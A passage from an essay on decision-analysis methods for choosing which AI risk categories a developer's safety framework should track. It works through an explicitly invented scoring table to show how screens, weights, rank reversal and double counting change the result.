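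Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the 24 sets of estimates, not as an objective threshold, because small changes in the wording of the scale could move a risk from one side to the other. The interval for false information, for example, runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes the reference level. If they had chosen 15% instead, false information would have fallen below it, and the count of 18 would have been smaller.

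The paper is less cautious elsewhere, where it argues that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable and probably require action. The comparison is reasonable if the chance is about 10% and the catastrophe is comparable to a dam failure or a nuclear accident. But the panel's figures are too uncertain, and its definition of catastrophe too broad, to establish either. The figures are better evidence that experts see serious danger in many areas than that any particular risk is intolerable.

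### What the 24 risks left out

The researchers don't describe any question that let experts name and score a risk outside the 24. They may have seen no need for such a question, since they chose the taxonomy partly because its makers intended it to cover every AI risk without overlaps. Experts could mention other dangers in their written comments, but those dangers could not have been ranked without a score. WHO's committee members, by contrast, could propose diseases of their own. The taxonomy is also likely to miss risks that nobody has written about yet, because it combines published lists.

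Adding a blank entry to the survey would have been easy. If several experts had independently named the same missing risk in the first round, the whole panel could have rated it in the second.

The taxonomy also includes the welfare of AI systems, meaning harm to AI systems that might be able to suffer, but none of the scale's ten areas covers such harm. Experts had to adapt the human rights column to rate it, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a judgement of the risk's importance. The researchers left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as evidence that the risk is unimportant.

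## A worked scoring of seven candidate AI risk categories

OpenAI tracks only risks that pass all five of its tests. A developer could instead score every risk on each test and combine the scores, as WHO did with diseases. The two methods can produce different lists from the same judgements.

The example below applies both methods to seven candidate categories. **The scores are invented** to show how the methods work and are not estimates of the real risks. A company scoring real risks could take severity and plausibility partly from surveys such as that of Saeri and colleagues, but it would need other evidence for the remaining three columns. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score always means a stronger case for tracking the risk.

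| Candidate | Severity | Plausibility | Net newness | Irreversibility | Measurability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 95 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Cyberattack | 70 | 95 | 75 | 60 | 90 |
| AI self-improvement | 90 | 65 | 100 | 75 | 65 |
| Loss of control | 100 | 50 | 100 | 95 | 35 |
| Manipulation | 60 | 70 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| Power concentration | 90 | 50 | 60 | 85 | 15 |
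| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 100 | 20 | 30 | 95 | 25 |

### Applying a screen

If a risk must score at least 50 on every test, only three of the seven categories pass: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and self-improvement. OpenAI tracks the same three, but the scores here are fictional, so they can't show that OpenAI chose well.

Loss of control and power concentration fail only the measurability test. Manipulation fails on newness and measurability, and nuclear weapons fail every test except severity and irreversibility. The screen gives all four the same result because it doesn't measure how far a risk falls short or how well it does on the other tests.

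The result also depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 40, manipulation passes and loss of control still fails, although loss of control scores far higher on severity, newness and irreversibility. At 35, both pass. At 65, cyberattack no longer passes because its irreversibility score is 60.

The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British government manual, accepts screens if people set the cut-offs independently and for reasons that would rule out an option anyway, such as a safety minimum. It warns of bias if people choose the cut-offs after seeing the scores. In this example, someone who had seen the table could include manipulation and exclude loss of control by proposing a cut-off of 40.

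### Averaging the scores

In a weighted average, unlike a screen, a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, biological and chemical weapons average (95 + 70 + 70 + 90 + 70) ÷ 5 = 79. The table gives the averages for all seven risks with equal weights, with measurability left out, and with measurability counted twice.

| Candidate | Equal weights | Without measurability | Measurability doubled |
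|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 79 | 81.25 | 77.5 |
| AI self-improvement | 79 | 82.5 | 76.7 |
| Cyberattack | 78 | 75 | 80 |
| Loss of control | 76 | 86.25 | 69.2 |
| Power concentration | 60 | 71.25 | 52.5 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 54 | 61.25 | 49.2 |
| Manipulation | 53 | 56.25 | 50.8 |

The same four risks rank highest each time, much as WHO's diseases stayed in the same groups when analysts changed the weights. But the order within the top four changes. Loss of control moves from fourth to first when measurability is dropped, and cyberattack moves from third to first when measurability counts double.

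If the other four tests share the remaining weight equally, any of the top four risks can come first, depending on the weight given to measurability. Loss of control leads when that weight is below about 11%, self-improvement from about 11% to 20%, biological and chemical weapons from 20% to about 24%, and cyberattack above about 24%. A company that reported only the top risk would leave out the choice of weight that mostly determined it.

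### What measurability should decide

The first four columns describe the danger, and the fifth describes the developer's ability to test for it. Because the total combines all five, a better test can raise a risk's rank even if the danger stays the same. For example, if a much better test for loss of control raised its measurability score from 35 to 75, its equal-weight total would rise from 76 to 84, which would put it first. A company could also keep a risk low in the ranking by never funding research into how to measure it.

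It makes more sense to use the first four tests to decide whether a risk counts, and measurability to decide what to do about it. In the example, loss of control scores highest on the first four tests, but its measurability score is 35, so a threshold would probably not work well yet and it would become a research category. The three risks that passed the screen would get thresholds. Power concentration would also need research if the company judged its score of 71.25 on the first four tests high enough to count, though the company would have to ask whether a threshold would be the right tool even with a good test.

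Vaccine planners have tried a similar separation. Immunization Agenda 2030's *Partnering with regions and countries to identify priority pathogens for vaccines*, a 2022 draft for WHO's vaccine advisers, proposes ranking pathogens on nine criteria, such as deaths and economic burden. It would leave the chance that a vaccine will succeed out of the ranking and use it afterwards to plan the next steps. It would also keep the quality of the evidence out of the scores, and instead record gaps in the data and test how much they affect the result.

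However, the planners had already cut a list of more than 150 pathogens to 65, partly by removing 27 that had no vaccine in clinical trials. They also proposed dropping any pathogen with too little data. Feasibility and evidence therefore still affected which pathogens could be ranked. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it left measurability out of its scores but scored only the risks it already knew how to test.

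### Why equal weights are not neutral

When the five tests are weighted equally at 20% each, measurability separates the seven candidates nearly twice as much as severity does. Measurability scores run from 15 to 90, a range that can change a candidate's total by 15 points. Severity, which most people would probably weight heavily, can change it by only 8 points, because all seven candidates are fairly severe, with scores from 60 to 100.

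For this reason, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, recommends swing weighting, in which each criterion's weight depends on how much the difference between its worst and best levels matters. It rejects weights based only on how important a criterion sounds. In the 2009 manual's example of buying a car, price should have little weight if the five cars on your shortlist differ by only £200, even if price matters a great deal to you.

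To set swing weights here, a committee would imagine a risk with the table's lowest score on every test (60 for severity, 20 for plausibility, and so on). It would then ask which single score, if raised to the table's highest for that test, would most strengthen the case for tracking that risk. If the committee chose severity, the swing from 60 to 100 would get 100 points. If the swing in measurability from 15 to 90 mattered half as much, it would get 50. Each test's weight is its points divided by the total. The manual suggests that members write down their figures before discussing them, and that those with the highest and lowest figures then explain their reasons.

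These weights apply only to scales that run from the lowest-scoring candidate to the highest-scoring one. Suppose the committee stretched every scale this way, giving the lowest of the seven candidates 0 on each test and the highest 100, but kept equal weights. Biological and chemical weapons would lead with 74.7, followed by loss of control with 73.3, self-improvement with 71.4 and cyberattack with 62.3. Loss of control would rise from fourth to second even though the committee's judgments of the risks hadn't changed. Stretching gives more influence to severity and irreversibility because those two tests have the narrowest ranges.

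### How a new candidate can reorder the others

With stretched scales, adding or removing one candidate can also reverse the order of two others. If the committee leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, self-improvement ranks above loss of control, by 66.1 to 65.3. If it adds them, loss of control ranks higher, by 73.3 to 71.4.

Adding nuclear weapons reverses the overall order of loss of control and self-improvement, even though nothing about either risk has changed. Without nuclear weapons, the lowest plausibility score is 50, so loss of control gets 0 on the stretched scale and self-improvement gets 33. With nuclear weapons, the lowest score is 20, so loss of control gets 40 and self-improvement gets 60. The order reverses because self-improvement's lead on plausibility shrinks from 33 points to 20.

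Decision analysts call this rank reversal. In 1983, Belton and Gear reported it in the analytic hierarchy process, and the Department for Communities and Local Government describes it as "alarming". WHO's 2017 ranking was open to the same problem because it gave each disease a share of a fixed total, so adding a disease changed the shares of all the others.

A company that expects to add candidates should keep its scales fixed, as the original table does. If it has already stretched them, it can give a new candidate a score below 0 or above 100. Nuclear weapons would then get −67 for plausibility, and the other risks would keep their scores and order.

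### Counting the same harm twice

Severity and irreversibility may overlap. If scorers gave loss of control a severity score of 100 partly because humanity could never recover from it, its irreversibility score of 95 counts the same fact again.

The committee can check whether irreversibility adds anything to severity by imagining two risks that differ only in whether people could reverse them. If it would rather track the irreversible one, irreversibility adds something. If it has no preference because the severity scores already cover permanent harm, the committee should merge the two tests. The manual also suggests watching whether people have to look at one criterion to score another. If they do, the two may measure the same thing, and a simple weighted average may not be valid.

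If the committee averaged severity and irreversibility into a single score and gave the resulting four tests equal weight, cyberattack would rise from third to first with 81.25. Self-improvement would score 78.1, biological and chemical weapons 75.6, and loss of control 70.6. Cyberattack would rise because its two lowest scores would count as one.

Scores on two criteria can be correlated without double counting. The manual describes a drug company that considers both medical need and commercial value. Drugs that meet a great need usually sell well, but the company may also care about need for its own sake.

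This rule is easy to break, even for those who adopt it. Immunization Agenda 2030 requires criteria that do not overlap, but its nine criteria include deaths among young children, deaths among everyone else, and years of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so each death counts under two of them.

### Why likelihood and severity should be multiplied

Adding likelihood to severity allows a terrible but impossible event to score well. Suppose nuclear and radiological weapons scored 0 for plausibility instead of 20, meaning that AI could not contribute to such an attack. Their equal-weight total would fall only from 54 to 50, still close to manipulation's 53. Multiplying the two scores avoids this because an impossible event would then score zero.

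| Candidate | Severity | Plausibility | Average of the two | Product ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 95 | 70 | 82.5 | 66.5 |
| Manipulation | 60 | 70 | 65 | 42 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The change also affects the full ranking. In the equal-weight totals, nuclear weapons lead manipulation by 54 to 53. If the product replaces the two separate scores and takes their combined weight of 40%, manipulation leads by 43.8 to 38.

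But multiplying scores works only if they are proportional to what they measure. A severity score of 100 would have to mean twice as much harm as a score of 50, and few committees score that way. Suppose severity scores of 100 and 60 stood for 10 million and one million deaths, and plausibility scores of 20 and 70 stood for probabilities of 2% and 7%. The expected deaths would be 200,000 for nuclear weapons and 70,000 for manipulation, so nuclear weapons would rank higher again.

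A company should therefore multiply estimates of actual harm by estimated probabilities, as Anthropic does when it roughly estimates expected damage. If there are several kinds of harm, the company can score each possible outcome on all the criteria and then weight each outcome's score by its probability, a method the Department for Communities and Local Government calls formally correct.

### Who has scored AI risks or other new technologies

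At least one AI developer has put a formula of this kind in its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues quote the formula, which gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

The developer correctly multiplies likelihood by the other factors. It also gives a higher score to a hazard that is hard to detect or predict, which makes sense because a company has more reason to worry about a danger it can't anticipate. OpenAI's test instead keeps a risk off the tracked list if the company can't measure it, although measuring a risk by testing a model is not quite the same as noticing a hazard. Stelling and colleagues gave the developer 0% for defining its method because it did not explain how it would arrive at the numbers in the formula.

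Other researchers have used multi-criteria methods to score aspects of AI other than risks. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) ranks reasons for developing AI ethically. Experts give ratings in words, which the researchers convert into ranges of numbers, and the best option is the one closest to a hypothetical ideal and furthest from a hypothetical worst case. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a tool for scoring AI policies, which its designers discussed with 24 experts. One expert objected that the attributes mixed goals, such as national security, with industrial policy, which is a means. Scoring measurability alongside severity mixes categories in a similar way.

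*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) comes closer to comparing the risks themselves. Chin finds that existing overviews choose and group catastrophic risks in a "fairly subjective" way. The paper describes six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether it spreads beyond the people involved. Chin uses these descriptions to find suitable safeguards and does not score or rank the risks.

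The most developed example is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which assesses what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. It covers four kinds of threat: biological, cyber, loss of control and power concentration. For each, it looks for scenarios that differ as much as possible on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, which give eight possible combinations of answers.

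For each scenario, they first screen a capability by asking whether it applies, whether a government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales, because they consider a reliable order more useful than a fine but noisy scale. A decision-maker then chooses a rule, such as "helps without backfiring" or "has no substitute in the worst cases", and counts the scenarios in which each capability meets it, rather than adding up the ratings.

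Most of their rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with international joint action and the mobilisation of government institutions near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use came first with 32%. These results are tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

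The same approach would suit the seven AI risks. If a risk must score at least 50 on every test, three qualify. Dropping the measurability test adds loss of control and power concentration. To insure against the worst cases, the rule could instead require at least 90 for severity and 85 for irreversibility, in which case biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, power concentration and nuclear weapons qualify. Only biological and chemical weapons qualify under all three rules, so people who disagreed about the rule could still agree to track them.

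### Are the numbers worse than no numbers?

The most common complaint about scoring is false precision, since a total of 82.5 may rest on a few people's guesses. At equal weights, only three points separate the top four risks in the example, so raising one of the scores for loss of control by 15 points would bring that risk level with the leaders. The zero point is also arbitrary, so a total of 79 does not mean that a risk matters one and a half times as much as one with a total of 53.

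According to Britain's Government Analysis Function, officials deciding on public spending may use these methods only to narrow down a long list. They must compare the shortlisted options by their costs and benefits, or by their cost-effectiveness. In its guide, the Function also warns against "simple scoring", in which people lose sight of what each criterion means.

People can avoid some false precision by supplying less precise information. Danielson, in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, notes that decision-makers often struggle to state exact trade-offs, and surveys ways to derive weights from rougher judgements. In one such method, they only have to put the criteria in order. With *n* criteria, the one in place *j* gets the weight

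(1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) ÷ *n*.

For five criteria, the weights are about 46%, 26%, 16%, 9% and 4%. In simulations cited in the 2009 manual, this method found the best option 75–85% of the time. When it didn't, the option it chose scored on average only 2% lower than the best one.

Suppose a committee ranks the tests from most to least important as severity, plausibility, irreversibility, newness and measurability. Rounded to whole numbers, the scores are 85 for biological and chemical weapons, 84 for loss of control, 81 for self-improvement, 76 for cyberattack, 73 for power concentration, 69 for nuclear weapons and 59 for manipulation. The same four risks lead as before, and the committee has to agree only on the order of the tests, not on an exact weight such as 46% for severity.

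Another reply is that the alternative to rough scores is often unaided judgement rather than better data. Linkov, Bates and colleagues argue in *For nanotechnology decisions, use decision analysis* that formal risk analysis needs large amounts of data that do not exist for many nanomaterials, and that it ignores useful qualitative information. AI developers face much the same problem with loss of control. A committee that discusses such a risk without scores still has to weigh severity against plausibility, but outsiders cannot see how it did so.

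A more serious objection is that people can choose weights to get the answer they want. Swapping plausibility and irreversibility in the ordering above moves cyberattack from fourth place to sixth, behind nuclear weapons and power concentration. Either order is defensible, so a company that wanted to leave cyberattack off its list could pick the second order and present the result as a calculation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* acknowledges "the impossibility of value-neutrality" in such tools.

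Fixing the weights before anyone scores the risks, as WHO did, makes this harder, but people who know the subject can often still guess which weights will favour which risk. A company can also publish the results under several sets of weights, including those its critics prefer.

Some conclusions do not depend on the weights. In the example, loss of control scores at least as high as power concentration and nuclear weapons on every test, and higher on several, so no set of weights can rank either of them above it. Biological and chemical weapons outscore manipulation and power concentration in the same way. Decision analysts call this dominance, and according to the manual it is rare in practice. A company that tracked a dominated risk but not the one that dominates it would have to dispute the scores or give a reason that the scores leave out.

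Mengesha and colleagues object to ranking risks by likelihood and impact because experts disagree enormously about the pace of AI development, and even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted. They would rather governments build capabilities that help in many crises. This is good advice for a government preparing its response, and it also supports general measures by developers, such as monitoring. But a developer can't design a test for every danger, so it still has to choose which dangers to test for first.

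Scoring can also leave out a criterion that matters. In an example from the 2009 manual, a family scores toasters on price, evenness of toasting and four other criteria. The Tefal comes first with 70 points, and a Kenwood comes second with 61. The scores narrow the choice to these two, but nobody thought to include size. When the parents go to look at them, they find that the Tefal is too long for their small kitchen, and they buy the Kenwood.
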